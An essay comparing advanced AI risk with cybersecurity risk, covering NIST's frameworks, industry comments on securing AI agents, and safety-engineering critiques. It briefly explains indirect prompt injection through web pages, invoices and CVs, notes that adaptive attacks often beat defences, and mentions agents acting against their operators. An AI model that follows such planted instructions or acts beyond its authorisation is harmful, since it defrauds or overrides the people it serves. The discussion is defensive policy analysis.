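# How Advanced AI Risk Differs from Cybersecurity Risk, and What This Means for Risk Frameworks

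## The cybersecurity model of risk and the framework built on it

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the information in them. AI risk management is a younger field that deals with the harm artificial intelligence can do to people, organisations and society. For example, a hiring program might turn away qualified women, a chatbot might help a criminal plan an attack, or a software agent might take actions its operator never authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the US Commerce Department, wrote widely used guidance for both fields. It published its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in 2014. When Congress later asked for a framework on AI, NIST modelled it on the CSF and published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023.

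Specialists disagree about whether the cybersecurity model of risk suits advanced AI. Some see AI risk as an extension of the digital risks that organisations already manage. Others point to harms that can occur without a break-in, and still others worry mainly about what the most capable AI models can do. To judge between these views, readers need to know what the cybersecurity model consists of and what it assumes.

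### How security specialists think about risk

Security specialists aim to protect three properties of information and systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information. A thief who copies a clinic's patient files breaches it. Integrity means that information and systems stay correct. An employee who changes a supplier's bank details so that the next payment goes to a friend breaches integrity, even though nobody has read anything secret. Availability means that people can use a system when they need it. Criminals who encrypt a town's tax records and demand a ransom breach availability.

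A risk to any of these properties has three parts. A threat is something that could do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that allows the harm, and the impact is the resulting damage. For the clinic, the thief is the threat, a server without the latest security update is the vulnerability, and the impact is the exposure of the patients and the resulting fines and lawsuits. In version 2.0 of the CSF, NIST (2024) asks organisations to record the likelihood and impact of "threats exploiting vulnerabilities" and to set their priorities accordingly. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists human errors and natural disasters as threats alongside hostile attacks. Organisations can describe a risk in words or estimate it in money using FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method based on the frequency and size of losses.

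This scheme is practical because it includes factors that defenders can control. A clinic cannot reduce the number of thieves, but it can update its server. Most defensive work is finding and fixing weaknesses, or limiting the loss when someone exploits one.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

The CSF is a list of outcomes for an organisation to achieve. Version 2.0 contains 106 of them, called subcategories, in 22 categories under six functions: Govern (strategy, policy and responsibilities), Identify (the organisation's assets and the risks to them), Protect (safeguards such as access control and staff training), Detect (finding attacks and other anomalies), Respond (acting on an incident) and Recover (restoring normal operation). For example, one subcategory in Protect is "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested". The organisation decides how often to make the backups,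 on what medium and with whose software, though NIST maintains online references that connect each outcome to more detailed controls.

Organisations apply the list through profiles. A current profile records which outcomes the organisation already achieves and how well, and a target profile records the ones it wants to achieve. The organisation then draws up an action plan to close the gap, and can repeat the process once it has carried out the plan. A regional bank might discover, for example, that it backs up its data every night but has never tried to restore it. Groups with a common interest, such as the firms in one industry, can publish a shared baseline called a community profile. NIST also offers four tiers that describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. They range from Partial, where people deal with risks case by case, to Adaptive, where executives monitor cyber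 risk in the same context as financial risk.

NIST's CSF is voluntary, although governments may make it mandatory for organisations under them. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each organisation writes its own statement of risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk it will accept, and may then reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. Two hospitals can therefore both follow the CSF faithfully and have quite different defences. NIST intended this so that one document could serve organisations of every size and sector.

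The six functions already apply to AI systems, as they do to cloud services and mobile phones. But NIST adds that AI has "many other types of risk" besides cybersecurity and privacy, and it refers readers to the AI RMF for these. Similarly, NIST already had a separate Privacy Framework for harms that can occur without a security incident, such as when a company embarrasses people or exposes them to discrimination by processing their data exactly as it planned.

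### What the AI framework kept and what it changed

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write the AI framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed a core of functions and outcomes, a set of profiles, and implementation tiers, and described this structure as similar to the CSF's. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) kept most of the proposal, including outcomes at three levels of detail, current and target profiles, voluntary use, and no prescribed risk tolerance, but dropped the tiers. Its functions also differ from those of the CSF. Map means establishing the setting in which a system will work and the risks that arise there; Measure means analysing and tracking those risks; Manage means ranking and acting on them, including planning for response and recovery, which are separate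 functions in the CSF. Govern covers policies and roles and applies across the other three.

The larger change is in what the framework is meant to protect. NIST still defines security by confidentiality, integrity and availability, but security is now one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should also be valid and reliable, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. NIST warns that these aims can conflict, and that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. The framework also covers harm to communities, society at large and the natural environment.

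In the AI RMF, NIST also says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until people can manage the risk sufficiently. The CSF includes avoidance as one way to handle a risk, but sets no level at which work has to end. NIST had considered extreme outcomes from the start. Its 2021 concept paper mentioned low-probability, high-consequence effects and the need for alignment, which means keeping the behaviour of increasingly powerful systems in line with what people intend.

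NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Part of the reason, a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework says, is that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, the attorney Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* The AI RMF has so far kept its name, even on NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

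Meanwhile, NIST has continued to apply the cybersecurity pattern directly to AI. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organizes advice on the cybersecurity of AI systems under the outcomes of CSF 2.0. The project continues as NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended this pattern to AI agents that act outside their instructions while a developer is training or testing them. Most of the technical controls in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) carry the code of a CSF outcome. For example, limiting an agent's access to what its task requires falls under the same outcome as limiting an employee's access.

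### Six assumptions behind the pattern

The CSF's subcategories depend on many assumptions about the risks being managed, but NIST does not state them. The six design assumptions below are an interpretation of the text that NIST has not endorsed, and another reader might divide them differently.

1. An organisation can list the things it has to protect. Identify begins with inventories of hardware, of software and services, and of important kinds of data. Much of the rest depends on them, because nobody updates a server they have forgotten about.

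2. People can recognise a bad event. Under Detect, staff declare an incident when an event meets criteria that the organisation has already defined. US law offers a definition to start from, which turns on danger to the three security properties or a breach of law or security policy, as NIST, NSA and CISA note.

3. The organisation can set its own tolerance. Govern includes statements of how much risk the organisation will accept. Leaving that choice to the organisation is reasonable as long as it bears most of the loss itself, or has to answer to those who bear the rest.

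4. The system changes slowly enough for someone to assess it. Staff are supposed to examine each change for its effect on risk. A gap analysis asks for more still: the current profile has to remain roughly true for as long as it takes to carry out the action plan.

5. Someone can check whether the organisation has achieved an outcome. NIST expects improvements to come out of evaluations, security tests and exercises. With the bank's backups the check is easy, since either the data come back or they do not.

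6. The organisation can respond and recover. Staff contain the incident, remove its cause, restore systems from backups they have verified and confirm that everything works normally. This requires a normal state to which they can return, and an organisation that is still there to do the work.

A difference between AI risk and cybersecurity risk matters for the design of a framework only if it breaks one of these assumptions. Many differences do not, even some large differences in impact. The CSF applies to the control systems of factories and power stations as well as to office computers. A failure in a power station can kill people, while a failure in an office loses a day's work. But the operator of a power station can still list its equipment, define an incident, test its safeguards and restart the plant, so it can use the same framework with a lower risk tolerance and stricter controls.

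A fair comparison has to recognize that none of the six assumptions holds perfectly in cybersecurity either. Teams lose track of servers, and intruders can sit in a network unnoticed for months. An assumption breaks when it fails so much worse for AI than for cybersecurity that the outcomes depending on it stop being useful. A broken assumption may undermine only some of the framework's outcomes. If recovery from some AI harm were impossible, the outcomes under Recover would help little against it, but an inventory or an access rule might help as much as before.

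### NIST's own list of differences

Appendix B of the AI RMF, "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks", lists fourteen risks that NIST considers new or increased in AI, and then five problems that earlier frameworks could not deal with adequately. The appendix compares AI risks with those of software in general, a wider category than cybersecurity risks. For example, a payroll program that miscalculates holiday pay has a software fault but no security problem. Most of the items still bear on at least one of the six assumptions.

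The largest group concerns checking. The data a model learns from may misrepresent the setting in which people will use it, and there may be no "ground truth", or correct answer, to compare the output with. A lender that uses a model to score loan applicants never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. NIST adds that standards for testing AI are underdeveloped, that developers can document only the simplest systems to the usual standard, and that it can be hard to know what to test. Models are opaque, and others may be unable to reproduce a developer's results. Building on a model someone else has trained adds statistical uncertainty. The bank could check its backups by pressing a button and seeing what came back. Most of these items reflect how few such checks exist for AI.

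Several items concern change. Changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how a system performs. Datasets become outdated. Conditions also change so that the data no longer reflects them, which engineers call drift. For example, when customers adopt a new way of paying, a fraud detector can begin to flag honest purchases even though no one has changed its code. NIST concludes that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance. Faster change makes periodic assessment harder but does not show that it fails, since an organisation can assess more often, up to a point.

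The items on scale are relevant to inventories. AI systems depend on large, complex sets of training data, and many contain "billions or even trillions of decision points" inside more conventional software. A company can easily record that it runs a certain model, but it cannot break the model down into parts and say what each is for, as it could with a conventional program. An inventory may not need that much detail, since security teams also list commercial software whose inner workings they have never seen.

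Two items make bad events harder to recognise. NIST considers the failures of large models harder to predict when their properties are emergent, meaning that nobody designed them in. Staff can hardly write incident criteria for a failure they have not imagined. NIST also says that people cannot predict or detect the side effects of AI systems "beyond statistical measures". For example, each rejected loan application may look unremarkable by itself, and a pattern of discrimination appears only when somebody compares thousands of them, so there may be no single event that should have triggered an alarm.

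Two of the fourteen risks fit the scheme less well: the greater threat to privacy from AI's ability to combine scattered data, and the environmental harm from computation. Both may be serious, but neither prevents an organisation from listing its assets, testing its safeguards or restoring its systems. At most, they challenge the assumption about tolerance, because the people who breathe a power plant's emissions had no part in deciding how much computation was acceptable.

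Apart from that, none of the fourteen bears on who should set the tolerance, and none at all bears on whether recovery is possible. NIST opens the appendix by observing that risks from AI can be "bigger than an enterprise" and reach all of society, and it presents both this and rapid innovation as things AI has in common with traditional software. In the main text of the AI RMF, NIST goes further on tolerance. It concedes that there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" as long as people cannot settle what level of AI risk is tolerable. On response, it says only that the complexity of AI systems makes failures difficult to detect and respond to.

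Three of the five shortcomings NIST lists in earlier frameworks concern harmful bias, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and the use of a model for purposes or in settings for which its developer did not train it. The other two concern security. The first covers attacks such as evasion, where someone crafts an input to fool a model; model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by querying it many times; and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The second covers the complex attack surface of AI systems, meaning the many points at which someone could attack them, and other security abuses that AI makes possible. Attacks of this sort have a threat, a vulnerability and an impact, and they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Detailed guidance on them was missing in 2023, and the draft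 Cybersecurity AI Profile is an attempt to provide some within the CSF.

NIST's Appendix B is nearly four years old, and its omissions reflect its age. Most of the items suit a system that makes predictions or recommendations for a person to act on. No item covers agents that use the permissions their operator gave them to do something the operator did not want. Abilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as skill at breaking into computers, are covered only by the brief phrase about security abuses.

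## The case that AI risk extends ordinary digital risk

In September 2021, sixteen months before NIST published its list of differences, Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci (*Response to "Request for Information"*) asked the agency to presume that AI risks extend the risks of other digital technologies "unless proven otherwise". NIST's security staff assume much the same, and many of the companies that write to NIST about AI agents want that to continue.

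### The rebuttable presumption

Grotto and colleagues wanted a rebuttable presumption that AI risks are not new, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that one is. They pointed out that a new technology does not necessarily bring new risks.

They also proposed that when AI exposes a gap in existing laws, standards and guidelines, NIST and its partners should first try to repair those, for AI and other technology alike. They should write new guidance only if the repair proves intractable, and should make it fit the old. Suppose a hospital notices that its checks on software suppliers don't cover the data used to train a diagnostic model. It would add a question about training data to those checks, and might find problems with its ordinary software too. It would write a separate policy on buying AI only if it could not make the existing one work.

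This order is meant to avoid a silo, meaning a separate body of rules and specialists for AI alone. AI rarely runs by itself. A model that schedules a hospital's operations reads from the patient database, runs on the hospital's servers and depends on its staff keeping their passwords safe. If one team manages the AI risk and another manages everything else, each may assume that the other is watching the connections. Grotto and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act as an example of the mistake of treating AI separately. It required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" but gave developers little guidance on how to comply or on how the rule related to Europe's existing laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

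The presumption covers digital risk in general, including privacy and safety, so a critic can't rebut it by naming a harm that doesn't involve hacking. Grotto's example, in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), is bias against people because of their race, ethnicity or gender, which was a danger in credit scoring long before lenders used AI. To rebut the presumption, a critic would have to show that the existing lending rules can't deal with a biased model even if they are amended.

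Grotto had been the White House's senior director for cybersecurity policy under Presidents Obama and Trump and had helped guide the CSF's development. He therefore knew the framework's strengths firsthand, but also had some stake in it. NIST partly funded the research, according to Stanford HAI. A bigger weakness is that Grotto and colleagues never define "intractable", so someone who likes the existing guidance can always propose one more amendment.

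People who saw AI risk as an extension of ordinary digital risk had hoped to avoid a separate framework for AI. NIST wrote one, but modeled it on its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF).

### How NIST's security staff extend existing guidance

NIST's security staff followed the presumption more closely. In 2025 Victoria Pillitteri, who leads the team responsible for the federal government's information security guidance, announced in NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI* a series of "control overlays" for AI. Controls are specific safeguards, and NIST's catalogue of them, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one technology and adjusts them. For example, an overlay for AI agents could keep the catalogue's limit on access and explain how to apply it to an agent that reads its owner's email.

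Pillitteri reasoned that many of the controls an AI system needs are "no different" from those for any other software, so NIST did not need to repeat them. The overlays would cover only what is specific to AI. The process around them would stay the same, because NIST says organisations can apply its general method for managing security and privacy risk to any information system "without modification".

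NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* plans security guidance for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. According to the project's web page, the guidance for all five is meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. It will therefore apply security guidance to AI without broadening what security protects. The work is also behind schedule. NIST hoped to issue its first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In October 2026 the newest document on the project page was still an annotated outline from January, which covered predictive models, the most familiar kind of AI on the list.

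The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. A bank would consult the first to protect its fraud detector from tampering, the second before letting a model sort its security alerts, and the third to prepare its staff for AI-written scam emails. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft has AI considerations for every item in the CSF. According to a NIST discussion paper (2026), it also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory in each area, so that organisations know what to do first.

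A NIST slide presentation describes how the team collected threats and mitigations from publications and meetings, assessed how CSF 2.0 already dealt with them, and then documented what was unique to AI. This method is close to the rebuttable presumption in practice. The people the team consulted agreed that the CSF was the right starting point.

So much about AI fit into a list written for cybersecurity in general, which is evidence for the extension view. But the team was looking for cybersecurity risks, so its method could reveal a missing safeguard against data theft, for example, but was unlikely to find a harm unrelated to security.

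OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* reports that, at a NIST workshop on the profile in January 2026, Pillitteri described AI systems as in many ways "smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra" and said NIST should not start from scratch. She was summarising a long-standing view, and participants had reservations about how far it goes. NIST reported that they supported the profile but said agents may need special consideration in all three areas. They also found AI systems hard to test, and nobody had settled who should be accountable for the results. NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the public comment period. It held three online working sessions in the spring and, according to the project page, is still reviewing comments.

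In October 2026 NIST applied the same thinking to senior management in a draft revision of SP 800-221, its guide to technology risk across a whole organisation. The draft treats AI as one discipline among several, and NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" alongside cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, industrial control systems and connected devices. The draft itself, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends that organisations enter these risks in registers and combine them into one profile, with governance that connects to the six functions of the CSF. Executives could then compare the risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. A bank's directors, for example, might have to choose between replacing an old payment server and retesting a model that approves loans. They would be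 guessing if two departments reported the risks on different scales. On the shared scales, however, harm to a rejected borrower counts only to the extent that it affects the bank's money, mission or reputation.

NIST's plans for AI incidents partly depart from the presumption that existing guidance should be updated before anything new is considered. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, the agency proposed both to update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cyber incidents, and to explore new resources for the developers of AI models. Grotto and colleagues would have finished the update first. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks.

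### What companies want for AI agents

In early 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and whether its existing guidance needed extensions for them. It received over 80 substantive replies in March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They found that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing guidance. They don't publish a count, but they name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade associations and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as examples. These respondents want NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to the AI RMF, the CSF and SP 800-53.

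The filers also told NIST that agents are categorically different from traditional software and chatbots. An agent can respond differently each time it gets the same request. It acts with someone else's authority, remembers earlier work, and can take many steps before a person reviews the first. Despite these differences, the filers mostly proposed controls that security teams already know. They want to limit each agent's access, isolate it from other systems, give it an identity that administrators can revoke, and monitor it as it runs.

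The filers generally consider indirect prompt injection the leading threat. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows them as if its owner had written them. Two filings cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Several filers therefore wanted at least one fixed rule outside the model. For example, a company's payment system could refuse any transfer above $1,000 that a manager has not approved. The rule works equally well whether the agent has been fooled, has misunderstood its task or is working perfectly. An organisation can restrict an agent this way without understanding how it reasons, just as it can restrict an employee.

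The filers have commercial reasons to prefer this approach. A large cloud company has already paid to comply with the existing frameworks, and a new one would cost it more. Companies that sell digital identity services, such as Okta, asked NIST to treat agents as identities. Trade associations wanted the guidance to be voluntary and not too prescriptive. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think any one company can dictate the result, because the filers sell many different parts of the technology. They worry more that NIST will choose one design for agent identity and give its owner a lasting advantage. Even a voluntary standard, they add, can become hard to refuse once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it.

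The filers may still be right, and the researchers at Georgetown have no product to sell. But the number of companies that want existing guidance extended is weak evidence that the cybersecurity pattern fits. The proposed controls are better evidence, because readers can judge whether a spending limit would stop a misdirected agent. Even filers who favour extension think existing guidance has gaps. Microsoft, for instance, agrees with the AI developer Anthropic that current incident rules do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

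### Adapting security methods to the most capable models

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk have also argued for borrowing from cybersecurity. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) wrote *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They take seriously the possibility that frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon, but still recommend starting with the AI RMF.

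Their central idea is defence in depth, which means relying on several layers of protection because any one may fail. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the break-up made two more useless, and the fourth, a single switch, prevented the explosion.

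Nuclear power stations use defence in depth too, but Ee and colleagues consider them a poor model for AI. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, accidents tend to follow a known sequence, and operators can make a plant safe by shutting it down. Cybersecurity has more in common with frontier AI. In both fields, the technology changes quickly, determined adversaries look for weak points, and new vulnerabilities appear constantly. Companies and researchers disclose about 20,000 vulnerabilities in common software products each year, so cybersecurity defenders have long had to act without a complete list of what could go wrong.

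Ee and colleagues adapt three methods from the field:

- The functional method starts with a list of outcomes, as the CSF does. A developer selects the most important outcomes in the AI RMF and puts several independent measures behind each. To identify how people could misuse a model, for instance, it might have two teams work separately and then ask others to attack their conclusions.
- The lifecycle method assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development. Its purpose is to catch problems early, when the developer is still choosing training data, and to keep watching for them after release.
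- The threat-based method catalogues what attackers do. A public database called MITRE ATLAS already describes attacks on AI systems. Ee and colleagues would add attacks that people carry out with AI, and would consider restricting access so that the catalogue does not become a manual.

They applied the first two to the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. They found gaps in governance, in reviews that would tie a model's release to the results of its risk assessment, and in monitoring and incident response after release. So the cybersecurity pattern can at least show what a frontier developer has left out. Comparing documents cannot show whether filling those gaps would prevent a catastrophe.

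Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar recommendation, though they are much less alarmed about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They would limit AI's access in consequential settings, following the standard security principle of least privilege. They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A persuasive email may read the same whether a marketer or a thief requested it, so it is hard to train a model to refuse the thief, but an email filter or web browser can check the link in the email.

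The practical advice does not depend much on the forecast, because email filters would be useful even if AI spread through the economy in five years. The confidence that people will stay in control depends on the forecast far more, and Ee and colleagues don't share that confidence. They list "sophisticated goal-directed AI systems" as possible threat actors, alongside terrorists and hostile states. This still follows the cybersecurity pattern, with the AI system itself as a possible attacker.

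### What the extension view concedes

Its supporters accept that some security practices transfer badly to AI. This is a substantial concession, because much defensive work consists of identifying a vulnerability, recording it in a public catalogue, rating its severity and installing a patch. With machine learning, the weakness can lie in how a model has learned to do its job. Someone who understands a face recognition model may be able to fool it with a slightly distorted photograph, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Stanford HAI makes this point in its account of Grotto's work, and cites researchers who consider such vulnerabilities "features" of the software instead of bugs.

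Grotto and colleagues expected "substantial gaps" in the existing guidance. One company may own an AI system's data while another owns its algorithm, which makes it unclear who is liable when the system fails. AI decisions are also hard to explain. Grotto and colleagues accepted that such features could require new risk categories and new ways to measure risk.

Ee and colleagues acknowledge that neither the CSF nor the AI RMF focuses on catastrophic risks. They think some frontier systems may need protection closer to what governments use for national security, such as computers disconnected from outside networks. When they wrote, frontier developers had no equivalent of SP 800-53 to choose controls from, and NIST's planned overlays would cover only security. The threat-based method deals only with adversaries, so it would help a lender whose loan model a criminal has tampered with, but not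 one whose model learned to discriminate by training on accurate records of past lending.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, concedes the most to the opposing view. It identifies four traits that no other single field of risk management combines: AI risk changes quickly, usually involves an adversary, takes many forms, and affects society as a whole. The commentary finds a precedent for managing each trait, but only the one for adversaries comes from cybersecurity. The precedent for speed comes from financial trading, and the one for variety comes from the management of large companies. The commentary recommends environmental risk assessment for harm to outsiders, because if a terrorist used an AI system to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the company that developed the system.

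## The case from harms that need no breach

Some safety engineers, whose field covers aircraft, reactors and medical devices, doubt that security is the right model for AI, because an AI system can do serious harm without an attacker, a stolen password or a fault in its code. Scholars who study technology in society agree, and add that a program that is harmless in one setting can do harm in another.

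### Hazards and threats

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, distinguishes security from safety by what each protects. Security protects a system from its surroundings, and safety protects the surroundings from the system. On a train, the lock on the driver's cab is a security measure because it keeps intruders away from the controls. The brakes are a safety measure because they protect the passengers and anyone on the track.

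Safety engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead a system to cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Security specialists look for threats, which could damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard. For a train, an intruder in the cab and worn brakes are both hazards. An engineer who lists hazards can include the intruder, but a specialist who starts from intruders has no reason to consider the brakes. Khlaaf concludes that safety analysis "can often subsume" threat modelling, the process of working out who could harm a system, how and why. She does not think threat modelling can subsume safety analysis.

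NIST's broader definition of threats narrows the gap because it includes human errors and natural disasters as well as attackers. But a security team that follows it still looks for ways a system could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a system can hurt people without losing any of these.

A system can cause harm even while meeting its specification. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. A car that always manages this has met the requirement, even if it forces other drivers to brake hard. The designers therefore need a separate safety requirement, which Khlaaf gives as a rule that the car must not cross a lane boundary if another driver would have to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

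For the same reason, Khlaaf criticises AI researchers who equate safety with alignment. In her view, matching a system to human values is one more design requirement, and engineers still have to check what harm the system could do while meeting it. An alignment researcher could reply that a car with human values would care about other drivers. Khlaaf argues that complex systems need a risk assessment however good the intentions behind them, because they fail in ways nobody foresaw.

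### Borrowed methods

Khlaaf also thinks that AI developers change the meaning of security terms when they borrow them. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a language model and then updating the model. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone would notice an attack. Khlaaf would call it boundary testing or stress testing. A customer who reads that a developer red teamed its product may believe the product can withstand attackers.

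Khlaaf has a similar objection to vulnerability scoring. Some researchers had proposed paying outsiders to report harmful behaviour in AI systems, as companies do for security bugs, and ranking the reports with DREAD, a security scoring scheme. She replies that such schemes rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design of a whole system, and that the scores are subjective even in security. DREAD includes points for how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, which cannot sensibly be scored for a biased loan model that nobody is attacking.

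Safety methods don't always transfer well either. Engineers can measure how often a valve wears out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, so Khlaaf rejects methods that rely on the failure rates of parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aviation, engineers build the argument from the start of development. Research on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, and relies heavily on tests in which the model did nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash during testing. AI developers can therefore adopt the terms of safety engineering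 without its practices, as they can with security.

### The operational design domain

Khlaaf's alternative begins with an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Evidence that a car drives safely on a highway in clear weather does not show that it can handle city streets in snow.

General-purpose AI models usually come without such a statement. Khlaaf considers their overall risk intractable, because people can use them for almost anything. Aviation regulators would face the same difficulty if they tried to certify aircraft in general, but they certify each design against the requirements for its type. Similarly, a company that uses one language model to screen job applicants and to write advertisements would carry out a separate assessment for each use.

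Khlaaf's version of the statement has five parts:

- the application, such as health care or employment
- the people involved, including those whom the system judges but who never use it
- the route by which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability
- the organisation's assets, including the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data

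Assessors look for hazards in each combination. They give every hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable), on a grid that Khlaaf adapted from a US Defense Department safety standard. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represents some groups. She rates this hazard 2B (critical and probable). The developers would then reduce the risk, perhaps by collecting more images, and repeat the rating until no unacceptable risk remained.

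Khlaaf doesn't explain how to estimate the frequencies, which she calls an open problem. The designers of a machine learning model decide how it learns, but not what it learns. The B in 2B is therefore a judgement, and is open to the charge of subjectivity that she makes against security scores.

### A hiring model that nobody hacks

Suppose an engineering company trains a model on ten years of its hiring decisions and uses it to choose whom to interview. The records are accurate, the software works and nobody breaks in. But the company has always favoured men, and the model learns to give women lower scores than equally qualified men. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that was biased against women, as the ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, mentioned in its comments on a draft of the AI RMF.

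The table lists some of what the company's staff might find with each method.

| What could happen | Result | In a threat model? | In a hazard analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the applicants' files | Applicants lose their privacy | Yes | Yes |
| A saboteur corrupts the training data | The model ranks people wrongly | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV | An unqualified person gets an interview | Yes | Yes |
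| Someone floods the system with fake applications | Real applicants get no answer | Yes | Yes |
| The model learns from decisions that favoured men | Qualified women get no interview | No | Yes |
| The company reuses the model for a different kind of job | The scores no longer predict who will do well | No | Yes |
| Recruiters stop reading the CVs the model ranks low | Nobody notices its mistakes | No | Yes |

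Even if the company defended itself perfectly against theft, sabotage, cheating and flooding, the model would still reject the same women. In Khlaaf's format, the entry for this hazard would list employment as the application, the applicants and recruiters as the people involved, the training data as the route and sex as the protected characteristic. The severity would be 2, since that category includes consequential errors affecting many people. One resulting safety requirement might be to compare the scores of equally qualified men and women before deployment and monthly afterwards.

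The example also weakens two assumptions behind the CSF. Staff would have no obvious moment at which to declare an incident, whether or not the law would recognise one. And they couldn't recover by restoring a backup, because last month's model has the same bias.

This conclusion doesn't depend on Khlaaf's definitions. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the fields by intention, so that safety deals with accidents and security with attacks. In their example, a checksum, which is a number calculated from a message, reveals accidental damage in transit, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new one. Detecting the attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key. The two definitions give different results for a fraudster who asks a chatbot to write scam emails. This is a safety problem under Khlaaf's definition, because the system's output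 harms outsiders, and a security problem under Lin and colleagues', because someone intends the harm. But the hiring model is a safety problem under both.

Khlaaf's argument, however, covers only risk assessments, which find the risks of a particular system. It leaves out risk management frameworks, which coordinate that work across an organisation. The hiring company would still need to know which models it runs and who is responsible for them, and the CSF's outcomes under Govern and Identify would help with both. Her argument also does not refute Grotto and colleagues, who wanted to repair existing guidance before writing anything new. She too would adapt an existing standard, though one from safety engineering.

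### Why a hazard analysis still needs security specialists

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish harm to a system from harm caused by it, as Khlaaf does. But they think the disciplines of safety and security each overlook things that the other would find, and that people who manage AI risk must explicitly include both.

Safety engineers usually try to minimise the average loss over the situations a system is likely to meet, while security specialists try to minimise the largest loss an attacker could cause. These two losses can be very different. If a payment model misreads one invoice in a million and pays ten times the correct amount, a firm that receives 10,000 invoices a year can expect this about once a century. But a fraudster who discovers which wording causes the error can put that wording on every invoice.

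On Khlaaf's grid, the firm might rate the error E, for improbable, and put it near the bottom of the list. That rating would be correct until the fraudster arrived. A threat can go on a list of hazards, as Khlaaf says, but the assessors can't estimate its frequency from past accidents, so they need someone to think like an attacker. Khlaaf allows for this by recommending threat modelling as one part of a larger safety assessment.

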